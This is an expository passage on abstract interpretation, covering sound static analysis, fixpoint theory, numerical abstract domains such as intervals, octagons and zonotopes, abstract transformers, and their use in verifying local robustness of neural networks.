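# Abstract interpretation: sound analysis of programs and its use on neural networks

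## What a sound analysis promises and how a program becomes a set of equations

Abstract interpretation is a mathematical theory for proving facts about computer programs without running them. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it in Grenoble in the 1970s. A program that reads input usually has far more possible runs than anyone could try, and often infinitely many. An analysis based on the theory therefore replaces the exact values in those runs with coarser descriptions, such as "negative" or "between 1 and 101", and computes with the descriptions instead. If the descriptions cover every value that can occur, whatever follows from them is true of every run. Compilers use such analyses to decide which optimisations are safe, and the aviation, car and space industries use them to check critical software. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to neural networks.

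*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) illustrates the idea with the rule of signs. To find the sign of −1515 × 17, we replace −1515 with (−) and 17 with (+). A negative number times a positive one is negative, so the answer is (−), and we get it without computing the product, −25,755. The same method can't determine the sign of −1515 + 17, which is −1498. A negative number plus a positive one can have any sign, depending on their sizes, and the method keeps only their signs. The answer is therefore (±), meaning "sign unknown", which is still correct because it includes the true sign.

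### States, runs and properties

As a first example of a program, Miné (2017), in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, takes a function that divides A by B through repeated subtraction, where neither A nor B is negative:

```
Q = 0; R = A;
while (R >= B) { R = R - B; Q = Q + 1; }
return R;
```

A *state* consists of the current position in the program and the value of each variable. A *run* is the sequence of states the program passes through from one starting state. With A = 10 and B = 3, R takes the values 10, 7, 4 and 1 while Q counts from 0 to 3, and the function returns the remainder 1. The *concrete semantics* of the program is the exact mathematical description of all its runs, one for each choice of A and B.

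A *property* divides a program's runs into permitted and forbidden ones. Many properties that programmers care about are *safety properties*, which forbid something that would happen at a definite moment, such as a division by zero or a read beyond the end of an array. Showing that no run enters a forbidden state proves a safety property. The usual tool is an *invariant*, a statement that is true every time a run reaches a given point in the program. In Miné's function, "R is not negative" is an invariant at the return.

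An analysis is *sound* if it never declares a property proved when some run violates it. It is *complete* if it proves the property whenever the property holds. A sound but incomplete analysis will sometimes issue a *false alarm*, a warning caused by the approximation when no run violates the property. Analysing Miné's function with signs alone produces a false alarm if the surrounding code needs a non-negative result. The loop computes R − B, and the difference of two non-negative numbers can have any sign, so the analysis has no information about the sign of R at the return. No run makes R negative, because the loop subtracts B only after testing that R is at least B, but the analysis loses this fact because the signs of individual variables don't record how two variables compare.

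An answer of "proved" therefore covers every run of the program, including those nobody thought of, while a warning leaves the matter open and someone has to look further. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) notes that people who build automated testing tools use the word "sound" differently. They call a tool sound when every error it reports is genuine, even if it misses others. In abstract interpretation, as in verification, a sound tool may report false errors but must not miss real ones.

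By this standard, Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, counts Hoare logic, a system of rules for writing proofs about programs, as sound. He excludes debugging, because it leaves out some runs, and bounded model checking, because it follows runs only up to a fixed length. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an analyser that answers "don't know" to every question is sound. Møller and Schwartzbach describe the engineering problem as answering "yes" as often as possible with a reasonable amount of computation.

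### Why no automatic method can always answer

Even very short programs can be very hard to analyze. Møller and Schwartzbach give a program with no loops that reads three integers and outputs whether the sum of their cubes is 42. Whether any input makes it output "true" was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when mathematicians found the answer after more than a million hours of computing.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. This is the *halting problem*, and some questions that look unrelated to it are undecidable too, because answering them would solve it. Suppose an analyser could always determine whether a variable keeps one constant value. It could be given a program that sets x to 17, then simulates some other program, and sets x to 18 if the simulation finishes. The variable stays at 17 exactly when the other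 program runs for ever, so the analyser would have solved the halting problem. *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, generalises this result. If some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program in an ordinary programming language whether it has that property.

In a second proof, Møller and Schwartzbach show that no checker can decide whether some input makes a program crash, even if the checker only has to work on programs that always halt. They assume that such a checker, P, exists. For any program T, they build a program S that reads an input w and simulates T on T's own source text, for at most as many steps as w has characters. S crashes if T answers "yes" within those steps, and otherwise stops normally. So S always halts, and some input crashes it exactly when T answers "yes" to its own text.

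Now let M be the program that takes the text of T, builds S, runs P on S, and answers "yes" if P finds S free of crashes and "no" if not. If M answers "yes" when given its own text, then S never crashes, so M does not answer "yes" to that text. If M answers "no", then some input crashes S, so M does answer "yes". Both cases are contradictory, so P cannot exist.

Searching all the states of a physical computer is possible in principle because its memory is finite, but there are too many to search in practice. Thirty-two 64-bit variables alone have 2²⁰⁴⁸ combinations of values.

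Something has to give, then. In Cousot's account an automatic tool must fail on some programs, and it can do so by not terminating, by being unsound or by being incomplete. Miné, following a classification that the Cousots published in 2010, sorts the main schools of verification by what they give up:

- Deductive methods, which use proof assistants and theorem provers, give up full automation and rely on a person to guide the proof.
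- Model checking gives up generality. It confines itself to kinds of system for which the question is decidable, often a model that someone has extracted from the program by hand, or to a finite part of the runs.
- Static analysis by abstract interpretation works on the source code as it stands, considers all runs and needs no help, and it gives up completeness.

The Cousots' choice had to do with program size. In *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, his history of the field, Patrick Cousot mentions the alternative of asking users to help guess the invariants, but objects that this hardly scales to programs of tens of millions of lines. In *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges*, he explains that some approximation is needed because of undecidability, and that the purpose of the theory is to formalise approximation.

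Undecidability means that no terminating, sound method can give a definite answer for every program, but one can still succeed on nearly every program in a particular family. Cousot reports that by 2008 some industrial analysers produced very few or no false alarms on the specific families of programs they were designed for.

### Orders, lattices and fixpoints

To carry descriptions through a program, an analysis needs a way to compare how precise they are. It uses a *partial order* ⊑, where x ⊑ y means that x is at least as precise as y. A partial order on a set is a relation with three properties: x ⊑ x always holds; if x ⊑ y and y ⊑ z, then x ⊑ z; and if x ⊑ y and y ⊑ x, then x = y. Two elements need not be comparable. Sets ordered by inclusion are the standard example. Among signs, (−) ⊑ (±) and (+) ⊑ (±), but neither (−) nor (+) lies below the other.

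A *lattice* is a partially ordered set in which any two elements x and y have a least upper bound x ⊔ y, the lowest element above both, and a greatest lower bound x ⊓ y, the highest element below both. In a *complete lattice* every collection of elements, finite or infinite, has both bounds, so there is a lowest element ⊥ and a highest element ⊤. For sets of integers, ⊔ is union, ⊓ is intersection, ⊥ is the empty set and ⊤ is the set of all integers. An analysis uses the least upper bound where two branches of a program meet, because the description there must cover what comes from either branch.

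A function f is *monotone* if x ⊑ y implies f(x) ⊑ f(y). For an analysis, this means that a more precise input to a step never produces a less precise output. A *fixpoint* of f is an element x with f(x) = x, and the *least fixpoint*, written lfp(f), is the one below all the others.

*Tarski's theorem*: every monotone function f on a complete lattice has a least fixpoint, and it is the greatest lower bound of all elements x with f(x) ⊑ x. The proof takes a few lines. Let m be that greatest lower bound. For every x in the collection, m ⊑ x, hence f(m) ⊑ f(x) ⊑ x. So f(m) is a lower bound of the collection too, and f(m) ⊑ m. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(m)) ⊑ f(m), which puts f(m) in the collection, and therefore m ⊑ f(m). The two inequalities make m a fixpoint. Every other fixpoint belongs to the collection, so m lies below it. In practice the useful part is a corollary: *whenever f(x)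 ⊑ x, the least fixpoint lies below x.*

*Kleene's theorem* gives a way to compute lfp(f) by applying f repeatedly, starting from ⊥, which produces the chain ⊥ ⊑ f(⊥) ⊑ f(f(⊥)) ⊑ … If the lattice has finite height, meaning that there is a limit on how many times a chain can rise, this chain stops rising at lfp(f). In a lattice of infinite height, the chain may rise forever, but its least upper bound is still lfp(f) if f is *continuous*. This means that applying f to the least upper bound of a rising chain gives the same result as applying f to each element and then taking the least upper bound of the results.

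### The equations of a loop

The 1977 paper applies this to a one-line program: x := 1; while x ≤ 100 do x := x + 1. Let X₁ to X₅ be the sets of values that x can have at five points in the program. Each set depends on the sets at the points immediately before it, so the program translates directly into five equations.

| Point | Equation | Least solution | Another solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| After x := 1 | X₁ = {1} | {1} | {1} |
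| Before each test | X₂ = X₁ ∪ X₄ | {1, …, 101} | all integers up to 101 |
| Test succeeded | X₃ = {n in X₂ : n ≤ 100} | {1, …, 100} | all integers up to 100 |
| After x := x + 1 | X₄ = {n + 1 : n in X₃} | {2, …, 101} | all integers up to 101 |
| After the loop | X₅ = {n in X₂ : n > 100} | {101} | {101} |

The second equation contains the loop. A run arrives at the test either from the initial assignment or from the end of the loop body, so X₂ is the union of the sets of states arriving from each. This makes the system circular, because X₂ depends on X₄, which depends on X₃, which depends on X₂. The five right-hand sides together form one function F that takes five sets and returns five sets, and a solution of the system is a fixpoint of F. Since F is monotone, Tarski's theorem guarantees that it has a least fixpoint.

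If integers are unbounded, the equations have exactly two solutions, and the second shows why the word "least" matters. If 0 is in X₂, it must have come from −1 through the loop body, because the initial assignment does not produce it. Likewise, −1 must have come from −2, and so on without end. These values satisfy the equations, but no run of the program produces them. Møller and Schwartzbach give a similar example, a loop that starts with x = 0 and adds 2 an arbitrary number of times. The least solution is the set of non-negative even numbers, but the set of all integers also satisfies the equations.

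The proof that the least solution is the set of reachable states has two parts. First, the reachable states satisfy the equations, because a run can reach a point only in the ways that the point's equation lists. Second, any solution contains every reachable state, by induction on the number of steps in a run. The solution contains the state after the first assignment, and if it contains the state after k steps, the equation for the next point ensures that it also contains the state after k + 1 steps. The reachable states are therefore a solution contained in every other solution. Møller and Schwartzbach, like many authors, call this least solution the *collecting semantics* of the program, because it collects at each point all the states that runs can reach there.

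Proving a safety property now means checking that the set of values that can occur lies inside the set of permitted values. Suppose the code after the loop uses x as an index into an array whose valid indices are 0 to 199. Since X₅ = {101} lies inside {0, …, 199}, no run reads outside the array. The proof also works with any *over-approximation* of X₅, a set that contains every value that can occur and perhaps more, as long as it fits inside the permitted set. Finding only that x is between 101 and 150 is therefore enough, but if the analysis finds only that x is at least 101, the check fails and the programmer gets a false alarm.

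Tarski's corollary lets one check a proposed over-approximation, however it was found, by applying F once. If each of the five resulting sets lies inside the corresponding proposed set, the proposed sets contain all the reachable states, for runs of any length. The claim "x is at least 1 before each loop test" passes this check because 1 satisfies it, and adding 1 to a number that satisfies it gives another that does. A claim that passes is an *inductive invariant*. Some true statements fail the check. For example, x is never −5 at the loop test, but the statement "x is not −5" allows x to be −6, and one turn of the loop takes −6 to −5. The solution is to prove the stronger statement that x is at least 1, which implies the weaker one.

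The exact sets are easy to write down for this small loop, but in general they are not computable, as Rice's theorem suggests. An analyser therefore solves the same equations over descriptions of sets, using a pair of maps, α and γ, to link each description to the states it covers. It also needs a way to stop when the iteration over a loop would go on too long or never end.

### Properties that reachable states do not settle

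Termination is a property of whole runs, and a correct invariant does not prove it. For example, the stated precondition of Miné's division function allows B to be 0. The loop then subtracts nothing from R, the test R ≥ B always succeeds, and the function never returns. The invariant that Miné's more precise analysis finds at the return, 0 ≤ R < B, is still correct, because no run with B = 0 reaches that point. Proving termination requires a further argument, usually based on a quantity that decreases on every iteration and cannot decrease forever. For B ≥ 1, R is such a quantity, because it falls by at least 1 each time and never goes below zero. Cousot notes that an analysis that records relations between variables can be extended to a termination analysis in this way.

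Analyzing information flow requires comparing runs. For example, a program that prints 1 if a secret password begins with the letter "a" and 0 otherwise leaks information about the password. A single run that prints 1 does not show the leak, because a harmless program that always prints 1 has runs with the same output. The leak shows only when two runs with the same public input but different passwords have different outputs. A list of the states reachable in single runs does not pair runs in this way, so a confidentiality analysis has to start from a richer description of the program's behavior.

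### Where the theory came from

Radhia Cousot attended the Marktoberdorf summer school in Germany from 25 July to 4 August 1973, where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants and working backwards from the desired result. According to Patrick Cousot, she wanted to calculate the invariants instead, starting with intervals to make this feasible. She knew intervals from numerical analysis and operational research. He objected that working forwards would be more precise. She reworked the method in that direction, and an example persuaded her. They later understood that neither direction is better in general.

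The Cousots worked at first in what Patrick Cousot calls complete isolation. Then reviewers and visitors brought related papers to Grenoble, including Gary Kildall's thesis on program analysis for compilers and a 1972 paper by Michel Sintzoff that contained a rule of signs. For a while the Cousots thought that others had invented everything before them. On closer reading, they found that none of these authors had a method that could handle intervals in loops. The earlier work also contained errors. Sintzoff's rule of signs was wrong, and Kildall's analysis of constants was not distributive, so merging two branches before a step can lose information that merging after it would keep.

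The Cousots gave a general proof that their algorithm was correct relative to a formal definition of how programs execute. They compared the analysis with the program's actual behaviour, whereas Kildall and others had compared one solution of the analysis problem with another. This is probably the most lasting difference from the earlier work. Patrick Cousot reckoned that their first full account, a 126-page report in French, had no impact at all.

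Before their 1976 conference paper, the Cousots also came across Peter Naur's "pseudo-evaluation", in which a compiler works through an expression using the operands' types instead of their values. Naur happened to chair their session and thanked them for building on his work. He also stopped an audience member who was looking for an example on which the algorithm would never terminate, pointing out that termination had been proved. The 1977 paper followed at the Symposium on Principles of Programming Languages in Los Angeles. The organisers had asked for a five-page summary, but the Cousots had sent a 101-page manuscript.

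### A neural network as a program without loops

In their simplest form, the neural networks to which researchers later applied the theory are easier programs than the loop above. A *neuron* computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and usually passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. The first two steps, done for a whole row of neurons at once, form an *affine layer*, which turns a list of numbers x into Wx + b, where the table of weights W and the list of constants b come from training. The most common non-linear function is *ReLU*, max(0, x), which is equivalent to the program statement "if x < 0 then x := 0". A *feedforward network* alternates affine layers with such functions, and a classifier built this way chooses the class with the highest final output. The network has no loops, so each layer's equation depends only on the one before, every run takes the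 same number of steps, and one can solve the equations by substitution from first to last. The property that researchers most often try to prove is *local robustness*, which means that every input within a stated distance of a given input receives the same classification. If the given input has class c, this is again an inclusion, since the outputs reachable from all inputs within that distance must lie inside the set of outputs in which c scores highest.

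## Choosing an abstract domain

An *abstract domain* is a family of descriptions, such as signs or intervals, with an ordering by precision and the operations that an analysis needs. The domain determines which facts the analysis can express and greatly affects how long it takes.

### From sets to descriptions and back

Two maps connect sets of states with descriptions. *Abstraction*, written α, takes a set of states to its description. *Concretisation*, written γ, takes a description to the set of all the states it allows. In the interval domain, α(X) is the interval from the smallest element of X to the largest, with an infinite bound where there is no smallest or largest, and α of the empty set is ⊥. For example:

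α({1, 3, 8}) = [1, 8]

γ([1, 8]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}

The round trip adds 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 to the original set. A second round trip adds nothing, because the abstraction of the resulting eight numbers is again [1, 8].

The two maps form a *Galois connection* if, for every set c and every description a,

α(c) ⊑ a exactly when c ⊆ γ(a).

The left side compares two descriptions, which a computer can do. The right side means that a covers every state in c, as soundness requires. With c = {1, 3, 8}, the description [0, 10] satisfies both conditions. The description [2, 10] fails both because it leaves out 1.

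It follows that α(c) is the most precise sound description of c in the domain. If a = α(c), the left side is true, so the right side is too, and c ⊆ γ(α(c)), which means that α(c) is sound. If a is any other sound description of c, the right side is true by assumption, so α(c) ⊑ a, which means that α(c) is at least as precise as a.

The Cousots were using both maps before they knew mathematicians had a name for such pairs. A colleague, Claude Benzaken, pointed them to Garrett Birkhoff's book on lattice theory. Cousot recalls that they still took some time to recognise their pair as almost a Galois connection, because Birkhoff's definition reverses one of the orderings.

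A badly chosen family of descriptions may have no such α. Miné's example is a sign domain whose only elements are ⊥, "≥ 0", "≤ 0" and ⊤. Both "≥ 0" and "≤ 0" cover the set {0}, and neither is more precise than the other, so {0} has no best description. Worse, their greatest lower bound is ⊥, which stands for the empty set, although 0 satisfies both. An analyser that relied on this bound could mark a reachable program point as unreachable. Adding "= 0" as a fifth element solves both problems.

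Some domains can't be repaired in this way. Suppose an analysis describes pairs (x, y) by polygons, and a program tests whether x² + y² ≤ 1. The pairs that pass form a disc. Because the disc's edge is smooth, every corner of a polygon around the disc lies strictly outside it. Cutting off a corner with a straight line that misses the disc gives a smaller polygon that still contains the disc. This works for any enclosing polygon, so the disc has no smallest one. As the Cousots point out, it doesn't even have a minimal one, meaning one that can't be shrunk any further.

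Such a domain has γ but no α defined on all sets. γ is enough for soundness, since one can still check that c ⊆ γ(a). But the designer has to choose a polygon around the disc without a formula for choosing it. Intervals have the same difficulty if their bounds must be rational numbers. For example, the set of rationals whose square is at most 2 has no tightest such interval, because √2 is irrational.

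### Domains that treat each variable separately

The simplest numerical domains, such as the *sign domain*, describe each variable separately and record nothing about how two variables compare. A finer version of the sign domain has separate elements for "> 0", "< 0" and "≠ 0".

The *constant domain* records either the single value that a variable always has at a given point in the program, or ⊤ if there may be more than one. It can find constants that do not appear in the source code. In one of Miné's examples, Y is 10 at the start of each iteration of a loop. The body subtracts 3 from Y, adds Y to another variable, and then adds 3 back to Y. The analysis proves that Y is always 7 when the program adds it to the other variable.

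The *interval domain* stores a lower and an upper bound for each variable, either of which may be infinite. It can show that an array index stays within fixed limits or that a computation doesn't overflow, and it is still one of the most popular domains.

All three domains need only a fixed amount of memory per variable, and an operation goes through the variables at most once. Analysers of large programs can reduce memory use and running time further by storing the descriptions in balanced binary trees. The two branches of a conditional then share every part of the tree that neither has changed, and the analyser can skip those parts when it merges the branches.

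### Domains that relate variables

A *relational domain* also records how variables depend on one another. An early example is Michael Karr's 1976 domain of *affine equalities*, which holds systems of equations such as y = 2x + 8. The analysis finds the coefficients itself. If a run reaches a point first with x = 1 and y = 10, and later with x = 2 and y = 12, this equation is the most precise description in the domain that covers both states. The analysis can therefore discover a relation by merging states that each give only the variables' values. The domain can't express ranges, because it has no inequalities.

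*Octagons* are sets of constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where x and y are any two variables. In two dimensions, they describe a shape with at most eight sides. Miné presented them in a conference paper, *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, and extended them in a 2006 journal article with the same title. A table represents the constraints. Each variable v appears in it twice, as +v and −v, and each entry is an upper bound on the difference between two of these quantities. For instance, the constraint x + y ≤ c becomes x − (−y) ≤ c.

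Some constraints follow from others. For example, x − y ≤ 3 and y − z ≤ 2 imply x − z ≤ 5. Finding all such consequences is the same problem as finding the shortest paths between the nodes of a graph, and the standard algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. An additional step combines the bounds on single variables, so that x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2 give x + y ≤ 3. The exact algorithm for integers is slower. Miné suggests treating integer variables as real numbers, which is sound but loses a little precision.

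*Convex polyhedra*, which Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced in 1978, allow any linear inequality between any number of variables, for example 3x − 2y + z ≤ 7. They are much more expressive than octagons but need much more computation. Even with two variables, a polygon can have any number of sides, so there is no limit on the size of its description. A box in n dimensions has only 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners, so an implementation that lists the corners needs space exponential in the number of variables, even for simple bounds. Miné describes the computing resources that polyhedra need as unbounded in theory and exponential in practice, and adds that they can grow unpredictably.

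*Zonotopes* take a different approach. They write each variable as a fixed centre plus multiples of *noise symbols* ε₁, ε₂, …, each an unknown number between −1 and 1. Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, give this example:

x = 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄

y = 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄

The absolute values of the coefficients of x add up to 9, so x lies between 11 and 29. Similarly, y lies between 6 and 14. The two variables share ε₁ and ε₄, which represent the dependence between them. Adding two variables, or multiplying one by a constant, only requires the same arithmetic on the coefficients, and the result is exact. Other operations, such as multiplying two variables or applying the ReLU function in a neural network, need an approximation and usually a new noise symbol.

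The symbols also link a variable to the program's inputs, and that link can matter more than the size of the shape. In another example from Goubault and Putot, a function f returns x + 1 if x ≥ 0 and x − 1 otherwise, and the program computes f(x) − x for some x between −1 and 1. The true result is always 1 or −1. If x is ε₁, the analysis can describe f(x) as ε₁ + η, where η is a new symbol for the unknown difference. Subtracting x then leaves η, which gives the range [−1, 1]. A smaller zonotope fits the possible pairs of x and f(x) more tightly, but it uses only new symbols, so it loses the link to the original input. Subtracting ε₁ from its expression for f(x) gives the range [−3, 3].

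Zonotopes are always bounded and symmetric about their centre, so they can't represent a triangle or the constraint x ≥ 0 on its own. Two zonotopes generally have no least upper bound, only several minimal ones to choose from. Goubault and Putot's general procedure for deciding whether one description is below another takes time exponential in the number of noise symbols, though they say an analyser doesn't need the general procedure. *Quadratic Zonotopes* (2014) notes that some uses of zonotopes on floating-point programs don't require merging or comparing them.

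The table gives the size of a description and the running time of a typical operation, where n is the number of variables and m is the number of noise symbols in a zonotope.

| Domain | Representation | What it can express | Memory | Time per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | One symbol per variable | x ≥ 0 | Linear in n | At most linear in n |
| Constants | One number or ⊤ per variable | x = 7 | Linear in n | At most linear in n |
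| Intervals | Two bounds per variable | 1 ≤ x ≤ 8 | Linear in n | At most linear in n |
| Affine equalities | Up to n linear equations | y = 2x + 8 | Quadratic in n | Cubic in n |
| Octagons | Table with 2n rows and 2n columns | x + y ≤ 10 | Quadratic in n | Cubic in n |
| Convex polyhedra | List of linear inequalities | 3x − 2y + z ≤ 7 | No limit; exponential in practice | No limit; exponential in practice |
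| Zonotopes | m + 1 coefficients per variable | y = 2x + an error of at most 0.1, within bounded ranges | Proportional to n × m | Proportional to m for a sum, to n × m for a merge; exponential in m for a general comparison |

### Three calculations

Suppose x is between 0 and 10, and a program sets y = x and then z = x − y. Then z is always 0. Interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 10] from [0, 10] and gets [−10, 10], because the intervals also allow x = 0 with y = 10 and the reverse. A zonotope represents both variables as 5 + 5ε, with ε between −1 and 1, so their difference is 0. The affine equality and polyhedra domains record the constraint x − y = 0, so they also give z = 0.

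Octagons also hold this information, in the constraints x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0, but the analyser has to use it. The conference paper gives exact rules only for assignments that copy a variable or add a constant to it. For other assignments it proposes interval arithmetic, which would give [−10, 10] again. An analyser that looks up the bounds on x − y in the table gets 0.

Now let the program set y = 2x and z = y − 2x, with the same x. Again z is always 0. Intervals give [−20, 20]. Octagonal constraints cannot express y = 2x because of the coefficient 2. The tightest octagon around the possible pairs has x in [0, 10], y in [0, 20], y − x in [0, 10] and x + y in [0, 30]. It still contains the pairs (x, y) = (0, 10) and (10, 10), so the best range it can give for z is [−10, 10]. Zonotopes represent x as 5 + 5ε and y as 10 + 10ε, which gives 0. Polyhedra and affine equalities can represent y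 = 2x directly, so they also give 0.

A relational domain doesn't always give a tighter range than intervals do. For example, let x be between 0 and 1, y = 2x + 1, and z = xy. Interval arithmetic multiplies [0, 1] by [1, 3] and gets [0, 3]. This range is exact because x and y are never negative and rise together, so they take their smallest values in the same run and their largest values in the same run.

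The zonotope forms are x = 0.5 + 0.5ε and y = 2 + ε, and multiplying them gives

z = 1 + 1.5ε + 0.5ε².

A zonotope allows only linear terms, so it can't represent ε² exactly. Since ε² is between 0 and 1, the usual product replaces it with 0.5 + 0.5ε′, where ε′ is a new noise symbol. This gives z = 1.25 + 1.5ε + 0.25ε′, which has the range [−0.5, 3]. The simpler rule that Goubault and Putot use in their proofs doesn't take into account that a square can't be negative, so it gives the wider range [−1, 3].

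The zonotope still keeps the relation between z and x, which the intervals lose. If the program next computes z − 3x, interval arithmetic gives [−3, 3]. In the zonotope, the multiples of ε cancel and leave −0.25 + 0.25ε′, which gives the exact range, [−0.5, 0]. *Quadratic Zonotopes* extends the domain with products of two noise symbols, so z can keep its square term and stay as 1 + 1.5ε + 0.5ε². The exact range of z is [0, 3], but an analyser that bounds ε and ε² separately will still get [−0.5, 3].

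### Combining domains

Intervals and zonotopes each do better on one of these questions, so it makes sense to run both and intersect the results. The *reduced product* of two domains does this throughout the analysis. It pairs a description from each domain, and the pair allows only the states that both descriptions allow. A *reduction* step then uses each description to make the other more precise.

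For example, suppose one domain records whether an integer is odd or even and another records its sign. If x is odd and x ≥ 0, then x can't be 0, so the reduction replaces "≥ 0" with "> 0". Doing this immediately can make later results more precise. If the program then computes y = x + x, the sign domain gives y > 0, because the sum of two positive numbers is positive. Without the earlier reduction, the analysis shows only that y is even and y ≥ 0. Applying the reduction at this point can't rule out y = 0, because 0 satisfies both conditions.

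Two domains that need little computation can together prove something that neither proves alone. In one of Miné's examples, I starts at 1 and X at 0, and a loop adds 1 to both as long as I ≤ 1000. The goal is to prove that X ≤ 1000 after the loop. Intervals show that I = 1001 at that point, but they give no upper bound for X because no test involves X. Affine equalities show that I = X + 1 but give no bounds. Together, the two results give X = 1000.

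The Cousots describe the reduced product as the least precise domain that is still more precise than each of its parts. They also point out that automatic theorem proving uses the same construction. The Nelson–Oppen method, which combines solvers for different logical theories, is a reduced product in which the solvers exchange equalities and inequalities between variables.

Another way to gain precision is to use a *powerset* domain, which allows sets of alternatives. Intervals, octagons, polyhedra and zonotopes have no gaps, so any of them that covers two separate regions also covers the space between. For example, if x is −1 after one branch of a program and 1 after the other, the smallest interval that covers both values is [−1, 1]. It contains 0, so a later division by x causes a false alarm. A powerset domain avoids this alarm by keeping [−1, −1] and [1, 1] as separate intervals. It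 can also describe the set {1, 3, 8} exactly, as three intervals with one number each.

However, ten conditionals in a row can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 alternatives, and a loop can produce infinitely many, so a practical analyser sets a limit. The simplest version stores up to k constants per variable and falls back to ⊤ when it would need more. With k = 3, it can represent {1, 3, 8} exactly, but adding a fourth number makes it lose all information about the variable's value. Merging the closest alternatives instead would lose less. A related construction, the *reduced power*, attaches a condition to each alternative, such as "if b is true, then x = 1", so that the analyser can select the right one when the program later tests b.

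### Matching the domain to the proof

Miné writes that no single domain suits all purposes. The choice depends on the properties to prove, the style of the programs and the computing power available. A sensible first step is to write down the relation that the proof needs, which may not be apparent from the property itself. In an example from Miné's article, X starts at 10 and Y at 0. Each iteration of a loop lowers X by 1 and may also, at random, raise Y by 1. The loop ends once X is negative.

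The property to prove is that Y ≤ 11 after the loop. An interval can express this bound, but an interval analysis can't prove it because nothing in the code limits Y directly. The proof requires the fact that X + Y ≤ 10 at the start of every iteration. Since X is −1 after the loop, it follows that Y ≤ 11.

The next step is to find the domain that can express this relation with the least computation. X + Y ≤ 10 is an octagonal constraint, so polyhedra are unnecessary. Octagons can also express R ≥ B, the fact that the sign analysis of the division function lost, which is enough for the proof if the analyser uses the constraint when it computes R − B. If the proof needs y = 2x, which octagons can't express, affine equalities can be used with about the same amount of computation. Polyhedra become necessary when the proof depends on an inequality with coefficients other than ±1 or with three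 or more variables, and a zonotope can't approximate the shape well enough.

Checking accesses to arrays whose size isn't known in advance often requires a relation between variables too. Miné's conference paper has a program that simulates random walks of m steps and counts where they end, in an array indexed from −m to m. The value of m is unknown during the analysis, so an interval with constant bounds can't show that the index a is in bounds. The analysis must establish −m ≤ a ≤ m. Octagons can express both inequalities. A domain that only has differences of variables needs less computation, but it can't express −m ≤ a, because that is a bound on the sum a + m.

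Even a cubic-time domain is too slow if it has to relate every variable in a large program to every other. The usual remedy is *packing*, which divides the variables into small groups and keeps a separate octagon for each. With 1,000 variables, one octagon needs a table of 4 million entries, while a hundred groups of ten variables need 40,000 entries in total. The analysis then misses any relation between variables that share no group, so a good division groups variables that the program uses together. Miné reports that with packing, the computation needed in practice grew only linearly with program size. This made octagons practical for Astrée, an analyser that checks flight-control software for Airbus. According to Miné's lecture notes, *(Non-Relational) Numerical Abstract Domains*, Astrée combines intervals and octagons with many more domains, but does not use polyhedra.

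## Deriving the abstract operations and proving them sound

A domain supplies descriptions of program states. For each kind of program step, an analysis also needs an *abstract transformer*, an operation that turns a description of the states before the step into a description of the states after it. For example, if x is in [1, 3] and y is in [10, 20], interval addition gives [11, 23] for x + y.

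### The best transformer and its cheaper substitutes

Let f be the effect of a program step on sets of states. A transformer f♯ is sound if, for every description a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

This means that if a allows a state, f♯(a) allows whatever the step turns that state into. When α and γ form a Galois connection, there is a most precise sound transformer, the *best abstract transformer*:

f♯(a) = α(f(γ(a))).

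The best transformer takes all the states that a allows, applies the concrete operation to each, and describes the results as precisely as the domain permits. Any operation whose result is always equal to or above this one in the domain's order is also sound, so a designer may replace the best transformer with one that takes less computation.

An unknown 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and an operation on two such numbers has 2¹²⁸ cases. *Nice to Meet You* (Peng, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the work needed to apply the formula directly grows exponentially with the number of bits. Designers therefore look for a rule that works on the descriptions alone. Where a compiler has no rule, it has to return ⊤, which is always sound. LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, has transformers for only 30 of the 1,713 special-purpose operations it offers for x86-64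 processors.

### Multiplication, tests and overflow

For interval multiplication, suppose that x is in [a, b] and y is in [c, d]. If y stays fixed, xy changes steadily in one direction as x grows, so its extreme values occur at x = a and x = b. The same argument applies to y when x stays fixed. The extremes are therefore among the four products of the bounds:

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)].

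For [−2, 3] × [−1, 4], the four endpoint products are 2, −8, −3 and 12, which gives [−8, 12]. The two intervals allow each of these endpoint pairs, so no tighter result is sound and the rule is the best transformer. With infinite bounds, the rule also needs the convention 0 × ∞ = 0, because an infinite bound stands for arbitrarily large finite numbers, and 0 times any of them is 0.

A test such as x ≤ 100 lets some states through and discards the rest. Applying the formula for the best transformer to an interval [l, u] gives

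α({n in [l, u] : n ≤ 100}) = [l, min(u, 100)] if l ≤ 100, and ⊥ otherwise.

In the loop that counts to 101, the interval [1, 101] before the test becomes [1, 100] inside the loop. If the result is ⊥, no run passes the test, so the analyser can skip that branch.

A common mistake is to derive a rule for mathematical integers and then use it on machine integers. Signed 8-bit integers range from −128 to 127. If x is in [100, 120] and the program adds 10, the usual rule gives [110, 130]. But on a machine that wraps around on overflow, 120 + 10 is −126. The possible results are 110 to 127 and −128 to −126, and the only interval that covers them all is [−128, 127]. An analyser that returned [110, 130] would wrongly report that the result is always positive.

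The rule for addition is thus sound for one concrete semantics and unsound for another. Some LLVM instructions carry a flag that makes signed overflow undefined, so a transformer for them may ignore the wrapped values and return [110, 127]. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic can similarly make a rule unsound. According to Peng and colleagues, unsound transformers have caused both the LLVM and GCC compilers to translate programs incorrectly.

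### From one step to the whole program

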